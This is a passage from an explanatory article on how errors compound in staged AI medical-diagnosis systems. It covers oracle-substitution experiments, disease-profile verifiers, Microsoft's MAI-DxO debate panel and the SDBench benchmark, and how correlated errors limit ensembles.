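A system can keep most of the savings if it stops when the probability of disease falls below the testing threshold, whatever the last result was. For disease C, a negative result takes a patient from 10% to 1.2%, which is below the 6% threshold, so the system should stop. A patient who started at 50% is still at 10% after the same result and needs another test. The threshold depends on the disease. If treating C did ten times as much good, the threshold would fall to 0.6%, and the patient at 1.2% would need a second test too.

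## How an early error reaches the final diagnosis

A staged diagnostic system can do well at every stage and still misdiagnose a third of its patients. Suppose it lists the true disease for 90% of patients. When the disease is on the list, the system orders the decisive test 85% of the time. It reads 92% of those results correctly, and it draws the right conclusion from 95% of the correct readings. Final accuracy is then

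$$0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.92 \times 0.95 = 0.67$$

Of 1,000 patients, 331 get the wrong diagnosis, and most of them go off course early:

| Stage | Patients still on course | Patients lost here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listing the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ordering the decisive test | 900 | 135 |
| Reading the result | 765 | 61 |
| Drawing the conclusion | 704 | 35 |

A later result may still lead the system to add the missing disease or order the missing test. If later rounds repair 40% of the 235 failures in the first two stages, 94 patients get back on course, and accuracy rises to

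$$(0.765 + 0.4 \times 0.235) \times 0.92 \times 0.95 = 0.75$$

Real repair rates vary widely between models. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases with three rounds each. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 34.4% were fully right by the third round. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight, while Qwen3 Next 80b corrected one of its 14. With those repair rates, the system above would end up at 85% and 68% respectively. The rates are probably generous, because each round opened with a new description of the patient that gave the models some information they hadn't asked for.

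Of the 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round, 50.8% were no longer fully correct by the third. Most of this drop comes from stricter scoring rather than from harm done by the later rounds. The third round required a precise subtype, and models that named the right cancer without it did not get full credit.

### When multiplying the rates misleads

Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives the exact chance that all of them succeed only if each rate is measured in patients for whom every earlier stage succeeded. Developers often measure each stage separately, which can make the result too low or too high.

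Multiplying the two stages' success rates gives too low a figure when the stages fail on the same patients. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 patients have typical symptoms and the system never fails with them. For the other 200, it lists the true disease half the time, and even with a correct list it orders the decisive test only a quarter of the time. Measured separately, the stages succeed in 90% and 85% of patients, as before, and the product is 76.5%. But 82.5% of patients (825) get through both stages, because the first stage has already failed for many of the patients on whom the second would fail.

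The same overlap makes errors harder to repair. All 175 failures involved patients with atypical symptoms, so the model has to succeed with the patients it handles worst. A developer who measures repair by planting errors in ordinary cases will overestimate how well the model repairs its errors.

The product is too high when a stage is evaluated on better inputs than it gets in use. The 90% above includes patients whose true disease comes last on the list. Suppose the system orders the decisive test 85% of the time when the true disease is near the top of the list, but only 40% of the time when it is near the bottom. If the true disease is near the bottom for 300 of the 900 patients whose lists include it, 630 patients get the decisive test instead of 765.

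### Tests that can't refute a wrong hypothesis

An early error also affects which tests the system orders. If the system wrongly favours disease A, it may keep ordering tests like the one for the blood marker in the earlier example, which was nearly as common in the other diseases as in A.

Bayes' rule would eventually expose the mistake, but very slowly. Suppose the system puts the odds of A against C at 9 to 1, and the patient has C. The system keeps ordering tests that are positive in 90% of people with A and 80% of people with C. A positive result multiplies the odds of A by 1.125, and a negative one halves them. Since four in five results will be positive, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

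$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} = -0.044$$

The log odds must fall by 2.2 to reach even odds, which takes about 50 independent tests of this kind. A test that is positive in 90% of people with C and 10% of people with A lowers the log odds by 1.76 on average, so one or two such tests are enough.

Psychologists know this habit from Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. People learn that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a hidden rule, then propose other triples to work out the rule. Many guess "even numbers rising by two" and try only triples that fit, such as 8, 10 and 12. The answer is always yes, because any rising numbers fit the rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines the same bias in how language models choose evidence to test, rather than in how they interpret it.

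The best measurements of how often AI agents choose tests that favor their own hypothesis come from outside medicine. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), agents diagnosing a simulated appliance chose actions likely to confirm their hypothesis in about half of all turns. They had little reason to do this, because they could learn separately from the game whether the hypothesis was right. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents ran 6,596 experiments to find faults in organisms. Only 24.1% of the experiments could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, slightly more than the 19.2% expected from random choice.

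Those agents nearly always came across such evidence anyway, but they barely used it, even though they ran a median of 16 more experiments after first seeing it. So poor choice of experiments was only part of the problem. The choice probably matters more in medicine, because a system that picks at random from thousands of tests will rarely pick the decisive one.

Models can also stick with an early diagnosis despite contrary results in medical cases. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a patient with onychomatricoma, a benign nail tumour. The model suggested melanoma early on and did not change this, even though skin microscopy, an MRI scan and the pathology findings all pointed to a benign growth.

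Some recent models resist a planted hypothesis much better than others. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a hypothesis planted at the start of a search shifted the final answers of two GPT-5.6 models by more than 40 percentage points and harmed their evidence gathering about as much. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the effect on answers was about 2 points in the opposite direction. These were search tasks, so the figures don't apply directly to medical tests.

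### Inputs a stage has never met

When an earlier stage errs, the later stages receive inputs unlike those they were trained and tested on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how much damage this can do in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. In a car-racing game, one of their test problems, a program trained on an expert's driving has seen only the positions the expert gets into. If it drifts towards the edge of the track, it faces a view that was never in its training data and is more likely to err again.

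Let $\epsilon$ be the program's chance of making a mistake in the situations the expert meets, and $T$ the number of steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. Then

$$J(\text{program}) \leq J(\text{expert}) + T^2 \epsilon$$

The total number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps, because a longer task has more steps where a first mistake can happen and more later steps that the mistake can spoil. Suppose the program has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and gets every step after that wrong. It makes 0.53 mistakes on average in 10 steps and 1.97 in 20, nearly four times as many. If the mistakes were independent, doubling the steps would only double the average, from 0.1 to 0.2.

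This result assumes that the program learns only from situations the expert reached, that $\epsilon$ is its average error in those situations, that the number of steps is fixed and that the cost of each step is at most 1. It is also a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach the quadratic rate, but that the extra cost grows only linearly with the number of steps when mistakes are recoverable. They let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. When the expert could correct any mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is.

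Diagnosis fits these assumptions only loosely. A work-up has few rounds, most of the harm comes from the final diagnosis, and language models learn from much more than records of expert work-ups. So the theorem can't predict a staged system's error rate, but it suggests that errors compound less if the system can recover from a mistake and has practised in the situations its own mistakes create.

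Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger that exposes a program to its own mistakes. The program acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the program reaches, and these answers go into the training data. In medicine, doctors would say which test they would order next after the system had produced a wrong list. Reinforcement learning in a simulator also exposes a model to its own mistakes. This may be one reason DiagAgent, which was trained that way, was 15 points more accurate than the same model trained to imitate hospital records.

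### Replacing a stage with an expert's answer

In an oracle substitution experiment, researchers replace one stage's output with an expert's answer to see how much of the final error came from that stage. Cao and Chen did this with 188 complex respiratory cases containing 1,455 medical images.

Each case has three stages. In the first, the model receives the patient's initial presentation, lists possible diagnoses and orders tests. A language model then extracts from the record only the results of those tests. In the second stage, the model revises its list and orders follow-up tests, and it receives later findings only if they are relevant to its new list and orders. In the third stage, it gives a final diagnosis. The model may never diagnose a disease that is missing from its early lists, because it may not receive the evidence for that disease.

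Cao and Chen compared this with two other conditions. In one, they replaced the model's first list and test plan with specialists' answers. In the other, they replaced both lists and both plans. The table gives accuracy, with recall (the share of the correct diagnoses that the model named) in brackets.

| Model | Own lists and plans | Expert first stage | Expert first and second stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
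| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 (0.64) | 0.36 (0.72) | 0.88 (0.90) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.38 (0.54) | 0.44 (0.62) | 0.84 (0.86) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29 (0.47) | 0.35 (0.55) | 0.79 (0.82) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.63) | 0.84 (0.86) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.56 (0.62) | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.82 (0.84) |

GPT-5.5 gains 6 points from an expert first stage and 52 from an expert second stage. The other models gain 5 to 7 points from the first and 21 to 49 from the second. The experiment doesn't establish that nearly all the damage happens in the second stage, even though the gains there are much larger.

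The order in which stages are replaced affects how much of the improvement is attributed to each one. In a chain of two stages with success rates of 50% and 40%, final accuracy is 20%. Perfecting the first stage adds 20 percentage points, and then perfecting the second adds 60. In the reverse order, the second stage adds 30 points and the first adds 50. Cao and Chen always replaced the first stage first, so some of the benefit of a better first list may appear only after the second stage is replaced.

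The specialists' second list may also reveal the correct diagnosis. It comes from a solved case and already takes the first results into account, so a model could do well by copying its most likely entry. The specialists' test plan gives the model access to more results, too. The paper doesn't report how often a model names the right disease when given the second list without any later findings, which would be a useful control.

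The scoring is a bigger problem. When both models used their own lists, Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, was nearly twice as accurate as GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 had slightly higher recall. Cao and Chen don't define accuracy, but they report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's diagnoses that are correct. I calculated precision from recall and F1, which gives about 0.28 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-14B. When models use their own lists, the calculated precision is within 5 points of the reported accuracy for every model.

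The accuracy score seems to behave like precision, so a model that names the true disease along with four wrong ones would score low even though it missed nothing. The frontier models probably lost much of their accuracy this way, and the paper notes that models often listed too many diseases. GPT-5.5's recall rose 8 points with the expert first stage and another 18 with the second. The second stage still matters more, but by a factor of about two instead of nine.

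### Checking each diagnosis against a profile

Cao and Chen also built a verifier meant to catch early errors before they spread. It holds a profile of each respiratory disease. A language model extracted these profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians then reviewed them. Each profile lists typical findings, findings that count against the disease, diseases it resembles, essential tests and the conditions for settling on the diagnosis. A model that proposes pulmonary embolism, for example, has to address the imaging evidence and other causes of breathlessness.

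The verifier runs after the first and second stages. It matches each disease on the model's list to a profile and labels each of the profile's requirements as satisfied, unresolved or violated. It can then remove a diagnosis, but only if there is explicit evidence against it. It can also add a similar disease that the model left out or an essential test that is missing. It passes these changes to the next stage as short notes, such as an instruction not to bring back an excluded disease.

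A language model scored the results from 0 to 1. These are the scores for GPT-5.5 with images:

| Version | Revising the list | Planning tests | Final diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No verifier | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Verifier changes the list only | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Verifier changes the test plan only | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Full verifier | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Full verifier without disease profiles | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
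| Full verifier without the check on stopping | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Full verifier with profiles by specialists | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Without the profiles, almost all the benefit disappears, so a second review helps little unless it adds knowledge about the particular disease. The check on stopping also matters, which fits the evidence that models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early. Profiles written by specialists were only slightly better than the extracted ones. The full verifier also raised the final-diagnosis score of Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 12 points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 10.

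The gains in the first two columns are large partly because the verifier adds tests and diseases that guidelines call for, and lists and plans score higher when they include what specialists required. The final diagnosis is a fairer measure, and it improved by 11 points. Language models did both the checking and the scoring, so a contradiction that one of them misreads early can still affect the final diagnosis.

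### Supplying only the decisive results

*DynamicDx*, which uses 71 patient videos, makes a narrower substitution. In each consultation, a model sees the video frames, asks all its yes-or-no questions in one turn, orders all its tests in the next and then gives a diagnosis. Every model gets its answers from the same fixed chart for that patient. In one condition, the researchers kept the video and the history but replaced the tests the model chose with the decisive ones and their results.

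| Model | Correct without video | Correct with video | Correct with video and decisive results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23.9% | 46.5% | 93.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.9% | 25.4% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 2.8% | 22.5% | 81.7% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 8.5% | 22.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 33.8% | 73.2% |

A neurologist who did the same consultations with video got 35.2% right.

Giving the models the decisive results raised accuracy by 39 to 59 points. But those results can also reveal the diagnosis, because the models received them without the normal and irrelevant results that usually accompany them. For example, the decisive results for one patient with an inherited nerve disease included a targeted genetic test. The last column is therefore best read as an upper limit on what better test ordering could achieve.

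A replay experiment in *DynamicDx* avoids this problem because it uses only evidence the models obtained themselves. Each model had worked through every case both with the video and without it ("blind"). The researchers then re-ran only the final turn, always with the video, and combined the history from one consultation with the test results from the other. The table shows average accuracy for the five models.

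| | Test results from the video consultation | Test results from the blind consultation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History from the video consultation | 29.3% | 17.2% |
| History from the blind consultation | 29.0% | 16.9% |

Replacing the test results with those from the blind consultation lowered the score by 12.1 points, whichever history the model had, while replacing the history lowered it by only 0.3 points. So the video helped mainly by leading the models to order more useful tests.

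The history may still matter. The records lacked answers to most of the models' questions, and in the video consultations 78 to 88% of the replies were "unknown". The replay also began after the models had ordered their tests, so it didn't measure any effect of the history on which tests they chose.

In an experiment described in the appendix, the researchers falsified some of the patient's answers, kept the video and the questions the same, and let the models order tests from the unchanged chart. At a corruption level of 80%, accuracy fell for all five models, including by 18.3 points for Gemma-4-31B and 14.1 for MiniMax-M3. GPT-5.6-luna ordered 13.2 tests on average instead of 8.5 and found about as much of the decisive evidence as before, but its accuracy still fell, so the false history probably also affected how it interpreted the results.

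In one case, a 34-year-old man had a hand tremor caused by Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, an inherited nerve disorder. Given his true history, the model ordered nerve conduction studies, which were decisive, and diagnosed the disease correctly. The researchers then changed seven of the 18 answers in the history so that it included a sudden start, weakness on one side and recent confusion. The model again ordered 14 tests, but they included stroke imaging, an EEG and heart monitoring instead of the nerve studies. It got none of the four decisive results and diagnosed a functional movement disorder, in which the nervous system works abnormally without structural damage. The experiment is harsher than practice because the model could not ask follow-up questions that might have exposed the contradictions.

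The charts in *DynamicDx* are partly invented. Case reports mention only the tests that doctors ran, so annotators and a language model filled in the other results to fit the diagnosis. When the researchers replaced the informative invented values with neutral ones, average accuracy with video fell from 29.3% to 19.4%, so the scores for ordinary consultations are too high. But accuracy with the decisive results hardly changed (81.4% and 80.0%), and the models still scored 10 points higher with video than without it.

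Missing evidence didn't explain every error. In 29 to 49% of the consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis, depending on the model, the model had received at least one decisive result.

GPT-5.6-luna also did no better choosing its own tests than using a standard checklist. It diagnosed 43.7% of cases correctly with ten tests it chose and 42.3% with the same ten-item checklist for every patient, a difference of one patient. With ten random tests, it got 25.4% right. A wrong early hypothesis can't change which tests are on a fixed checklist, which may partly make up for the checklist not being tailored to the patient.

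### What the two experiments have in common

Models in both studies could usually name the disease once someone else had worked out what to investigate. Both studies suggest that a better first list of possible causes doesn't help much by itself. In Cao and Chen's study, the specialists' first list and test plan added only 5 to 7 points. In *DynamicDx*, the true cause was on only 7 to 10% of the lists that models made from the video. Adding causes from a literature search raised this to 62 to 65%, but accuracy clearly improved for only two of the five models. A longer list makes higher accuracy possible, but the system still has to order the test that identifies the true cause.

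Cao and Chen replaced the list and the test plan together, and the new plan also brought new results, so their experiment can't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of better evidence. The replay in *DynamicDx* changed only the test results, so it is stronger evidence that missing results cause wrong diagnoses. But it covers only one round of testing, many of its patients had rare conditions that need a specific confirming test, and none of its five models was among the strongest of 2026. The frontier models in Cao and Chen's study had two rounds, and much of their apparent error came from naming too many diseases.

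### Finding the earliest consequential error

When a diagnosis is wrong, a developer needs to find the earliest consequential error, the first mistake that changed the outcome, which may have happened before the final stage. Suppose a system had diagnosed dementia in the Swiss patient with epilepsy and never ordered an EEG. If dementia was a sensible conclusion from the evidence it had, improving the final stage wouldn't have helped. An early mistake that the system later corrects doesn't count. If the system leaves epilepsy off its first list of possible diagnoses but adds it when the patient starts twitching, and then orders the EEG, the omission does no lasting harm.

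Models are poor at finding an early error when they review a whole case at once. *MemDoctor* (2026) found this problem in a system that answers questions from stored memories. The researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and asked which stage had failed, and it blamed the final answer stage 74% of the time. Repairs based on its choice of stage fixed 32% of the failures, about the same as answering again (31%). An early version of the paper's method, which checked one stage at a time, fixed 60%.

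A reviewer who reads a model's reasoning can also miss the error. Braitsch and colleagues found that 91% of the reasoning they scored met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning and only 8.8% contained errors, yet fewer than half of the diagnoses in their study were fully correct. A test that the model never considered won't appear in its reasoning, so the reviewer has to know that it was needed.

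*MedEvo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the first consequential error in a failed answer to a question about a medical image. The answer is split into steps, and a second model, the auditor, marks that error and the last valid step before it. The auditor starts near the step where the first model was most uncertain about its wording, because uncertain steps are wrong more often (64.1% in the most uncertain group and 16.2% in the least). The auditor doesn't have the correct answer, so it has to find a fault in the reasoning itself and can't just look for the step where the reasoning departs from that answer.

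The auditor classifies the error as misreading the image, faulty reasoning, failing to tell similar diseases apart, or missing knowledge. It then writes a hint that doesn't reveal the answer, such as a suggestion to look again at one part of the image. The first model keeps its valid steps and rewrites the rest. This repaired 71.8% of the failures, compared with 64.5% for generic hints, 57.8% when the model rewrote everything with a hint, and 36.7% when it rewrote everything without one. In a sample, human reviewers accepted 84.5% of the points the auditor had chosen.

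A successful repair doesn't prove that the auditor found the cause. As the 36.7% figure shows, a model often gets the answer right on another attempt without any help, and Wang and colleagues allowed up to five attempts per failure. Developers should therefore compare reruns with and without the correction.

Applying this to a staged system takes more work because a rerun may need results for tests that the first run never ordered. The developer therefore needs a complete chart, like those in *DynamicDx*, or a simulator. For the Swiss patient, the developer could add epilepsy to the first list, change nothing else and run the case several times. If the system now usually orders an EEG and diagnoses epilepsy, but usually fails to without the change, leaving epilepsy off the list was the earliest consequential error. Adding one disease also reveals much less to the system than supplying an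 expert's whole list. If the system still doesn't order the EEG, the developer can keep epilepsy on the list, add the order for the EEG and run the case again. If the diagnosis changes only after both corrections, both stages need fixing.

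## Panels, challengers and other checks inside the system

Tracing an error after a case has gone wrong can help only later patients, so developers also build checks into the system to catch mistakes while there is still time to order another test. VeriDx's verifier does this using written disease profiles. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses debate instead, with one language model playing a panel of doctors, some of whom have the role of criticising the others.

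### One round of MAI-DxO

Nori and colleagues designed the panel with help from physicians. In every round the model plays five roles:

| Role | Job |
| --- | --- |
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate those diseases |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis |
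| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that would reveal the same thing and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent |

The roles on the panel debate until they agree to ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which requires certainty above a threshold. In one version, a separate call to a language model first estimates the price of the tests, and the panel can then cancel some of them. The next round begins with the answers or results.

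The challenger is meant to prevent the one-sided testing described earlier. If the model favours disease A and orders a test for a blood marker that is nearly as common in the other diseases, the same model, acting as challenger, should object and request the test for disease C instead.

The design can still miss a rare and deadly disease, because its list holds only the three most probable diseases. For the 70-year-old man with pain in his side, a ruptured aortic aneurysm could easily come fourth, behind a kidney stone, a kidney infection and a strained muscle. One role is assigned to argue for saving money, but none is assigned to keep rare and deadly diseases under consideration. The challenger might mention the aneurysm, but its instructions are about the leading diagnosis. The decision to stop also depends on the model's certainty, which is often badly calibrated.

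### The hand-sanitiser case

In one case from Nori and colleagues, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated after drinking hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, fixed on antibiotic toxicity. It ordered expensive tests, including a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431.

Using the panel, MAI-DxO flagged a possible toxic exposure in the hospital in the first round because of the timing. It asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone, which the body makes from the isopropyl alcohol in some sanitisers. The diagnosis was correct and cost $795.

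The panel had the right idea from the start, so it had no early mistake to correct. The case is therefore an example of a better first list and offers little evidence about the challenger. Nori and colleagues also read other cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. They report that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, but this is an impression from selected cases. The versions of MAI-DxO that they compared differed in whether the panel could ask questions, order tests or track its spending. All of them used the same roles, so the comparisons can't isolate the challenger's contribution.

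The case also depended on an honest answer. In the simulation, a language model answers questions from the case file, so a direct question gets a true answer, but a real patient who has been drinking the ward's hand sanitiser may well deny it.

### How SDBench produces a score

The case comes from SDBench, Nori and colleagues' benchmark of 304 journal cases. Its gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, follows rules written by physicians. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work" and doesn't interpret results. It reveals a finding characteristic of a single disease only when the solver orders the exact test that would show it. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis.

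A second model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, where four or five counts as correct. Four means the core disease is right and a missing detail would hardly change the patient's care. The judge was o3, which also powered the best version of MAI-DxO, so the model was grading its own work. To check this, Microsoft's physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from human doctors. They disagreed with the judge on five and thought it had been too strict on four of them, so self-grading doesn't seem to have inflated the score.

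Each visit to a doctor costs $300 in the benchmark, and tests cost what a large US health system charged in 2023. Nori and colleagues use money as a stand-in for other burdens, such as invasiveness and waiting time. This measure is rough because an MRI scan can be expensive but fairly safe, while a cheaper procedure can cause serious complications.

### How much the panel adds

The current results come from the October 2026 *Science* study. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 journal cases and 80.3% of 325 emergency department admission records. Generalist physicians averaged 36.1% and 46.8%, respectively.

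The physicians who scored 36.1% could consult textbooks and online references. Physicians without them got 22% of the journal cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), close to the 20% in the 2025 preprint, where the physicians also had no references. The comparison didn't include specialists or teams of doctors, who would normally handle such difficult cases.

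Most of MAI-DxO's lead comes from the underlying models. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) gives the following accuracy on the journal cases for models with a simple prompt and with the panel:

| Model | Alone | With the panel | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 72% | almost 87% | about 15 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% | about 4 |

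MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 scored 47 points higher than the physicians who had references. GPT-5 alone scored 43 points higher than them, so the panel accounts for about a tenth of the lead, or 13 of the 304 patients. References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, more than the panel raised GPT-5's. Gemini with the panel did worse than GPT-5 without it.

GPT-5.5 gained much more from the panel, 15 points, but it had started with a lower score than its predecessor. Part of that gain may therefore make up for a simple prompt that suited it badly.

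On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference to accuracy or cost. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with and without it, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), which relays a report from the news site TechCrunch. The panel therefore helped least on the more typical cases, which are the ones a hospital would most often use it for.

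On hard cases, the panel's clearer benefit for a strong model is fewer or cheaper tests. The panel cut GPT-5's estimated cost per case from about $8,400 to about $5,400. The pattern was the same with o3 in the preprint. Its cost fell from $7,850 to $4,735, while its accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.9%, which wasn't statistically significant. A stricter budget lowered the cost to $2,396 and accuracy to 79.9%. That saved about $2,300 more per patient but lost about six correct diagnoses among the 304 cases, so about $117,000 was saved on tests for each diagnosis lost. That saving would be worthwhile if the missed disease was harmless, but not if it was a treatable cancer.

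### Patients with nothing seriously wrong

None of the patients in the preprint was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO raises a false alarm. That rate matters for safety. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 83% of people with a serious disease but also gives a serious diagnosis to 20% of people who don't have one. It would score 83% on a benchmark of seriously ill patients. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, it would correctly diagnose 83 of them, diagnose the other 17 with the wrong serious disease, and raise a false alarm for 180 of the remaining 900. Only about 30% of its serious diagnoses would be correct.

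The emergency cases probably don't fill this gap. They come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of visits to a Boston emergency department (Blanco, 2026, *MAI-DxO de Microsoft*), but ICT&health describes the 325 records as admissions. Doctors generally admit people too ill to go home, so a sample of admissions leaves out most of those whose chest pain came from a pulled muscle. Such a sample includes more ordinary diseases, but its patients aren't much healthier. Overall accuracy also counts a false alarm and a missed disease as the same kind of error. Microsoft's planned hospital study could include people whom doctors send home.

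### Tests that seldom mislead

The gatekeeper's invented results removed the clue that "Not Available" gave, but they may be more reliable than real results. The gatekeeper has the diagnosis and instructions to keep invented results consistent with the case, so it is unlikely to produce a false positive, a blurred scan or a potassium value from a damaged sample. The physicians who reviewed its replies looked for leaked clues and other improper disclosures, not for whether the results were as unreliable as real ones.

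The physicians in the preprint ordered an average of 7.2 tests per case. Seven independent tests, each with 95% specificity, have a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive in someone who has none of the diseases tested for.

The challenger also looks more useful than it is when every test result fits the true disease. Suppose the panel puts disease A at 90% and its rival C at 10%, and the challenger asks for a test for C with 90% sensitivity and specificity. By Bayes' rule, a positive result from a real test like this makes the two diseases equally likely, so a panel that then drops A would be wrong half the time. But if every result fits the true disease, a positive test means that the patient has C, and the same panel would always be right.

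SDBench can't distinguish a panel that weighs contrary evidence properly from one that drops its diagnosis after any contrary result. A simple addition would be to have the gatekeeper return wrong results at each test's known error rate. Developers could then measure how often the panel orders a second, independent test before changing its diagnosis.

### When a challenge does more harm than good

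A challenger can turn wrong diagnoses into right ones, and it can also talk the panel out of right ones. Let $b$ be the accuracy before the challenge, $s$ the share of wrong diagnoses that it corrects and $f$ the share of right ones that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

$$b(1 - f) + (1 - b)s$$

Suppose a challenger corrects 30% of wrong diagnoses and changes 5% of right ones to wrong. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 12.5 percentage points, one at 80% gains 2, and one at 90% loses 1.5. More accurate models benefit less because they have fewer errors to correct and more right diagnoses that the challenger can change to wrong.

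This could partly explain why the panel helped Gemini 2.5 Flash so much and GPT-5 so little. Сизов reports that Microsoft's researchers attribute the shrinking gains to models approaching the maximum possible score. That is true but incomplete, because if the challenger spoils some right answers, the gain can fall below zero before a model reaches the maximum. Developers should therefore report $s$ and $f$ separately, since a net gain of 2 points could be 6 points of corrected diagnoses minus 4 points of spoiled ones.

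A challenger that runs on the same model tends to have a low $s$ for some kinds of error. If the model lacks the information that a drug can cause the patient's symptoms, the challenger lacks it too. If an image model describes a blurred scan as "clot in the right lung", all five roles receive that same description. Similarly, VeriDx's verifier added very little without its disease profiles.

But a model can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it, as GPT-4o often did when it ignored or misread clues about patients with gastrointestinal symptoms. An instruction to look for contrary evidence could help with such errors. So a challenger is more promising when a model has neglected clues than when it lacks knowledge or has received faulty inputs.

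Panels also risk spoiling a right answer. In *ROUNDS*, a wrong opinion did much more damage when it came from clinicians than from untrained neighbours, although neither group offered any new findings. MAI-DxO gives every role a doctor's title, so a debate between these roles could have a similar effect. But *ROUNDS* didn't test one model playing several doctors, and the size of the effect inside a panel could be quite different.

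A panel can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the first role proposes dementia for the Swiss patient with epilepsy. The next role chooses tests with dementia in mind, and the challenger objects only weakly because nothing in the record clearly points to another diagnosis. The checklist role then correctly finds the reasoning consistent. Five roles have now accepted dementia based on the same set of findings.

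A panel would work better if each member wrote down a diagnosis before reading the others'. If they disagree, the system can keep the minority diagnosis on the list of possible diagnoses and look for a test that would distinguish between them. This works best when the members are separate models or have different information. If one model writes all five parts in a single text, the later parts can't be independent of the earlier ones.

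### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble runs several models, or the same model several times, and combines their answers. It helps only to the extent that the runs make different errors. Suppose three runs each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has disease C, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each run's errors are shared. All three runs are wrong for the same reason in 10% of patients. In the other 90%, each run errs independently about 11% of the time, which brings its total error rate to 20%.

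| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| All three agree | 52.0% | 73.3% |
| Wrong when all three agree | 1.5% | 13.8% |

The majority is only slightly less accurate in the second case, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. When all three answers match, they are wrong almost one time in seven, though a doctor might assume that a mistake is very unlikely. Adding more runs won't bring accuracy above 90%, because all of them fail on the same 10% of patients.

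Nori and colleagues ran several o3 panels in parallel and had another panel choose the final diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 85.5%. If the panels' errors were independent, a majority vote of three such panels on a yes-or-no question would be 91% accurate. Open-ended diagnoses should be easier to combine, because independent runs would rarely make the same wrong guess. The ensemble removed only about a fifth of a single panel's errors, so the panels probably shared many of them.

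The costs also suggest that the panels ordered many of the same tests. The ensemble's tests cost $7,184 per case, counting duplicates once, which is about one and a half times the cost of a single panel's tests. Even if the ensemble had only two panels, about half of each panel's spending must have gone on tests that the other also ordered.

Using models from different companies in a panel should make their errors less alike, and MAI-DxO can run on any capable model. But these models learn from much of the same medical text, so their errors won't be fully independent. Giving the panel members different evidence may help more. One could examine the scan itself while another sees only the history and blood values, so a misread scan wouldn't mislead both.

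Parallel panels also increase the patient's chance of a false positive or a complication, because in the ensemble the patient has every test that any panel ordered. It would be safer for the panels to deliberate separately and then agree on one short list of tests.

### Declining to diagnose

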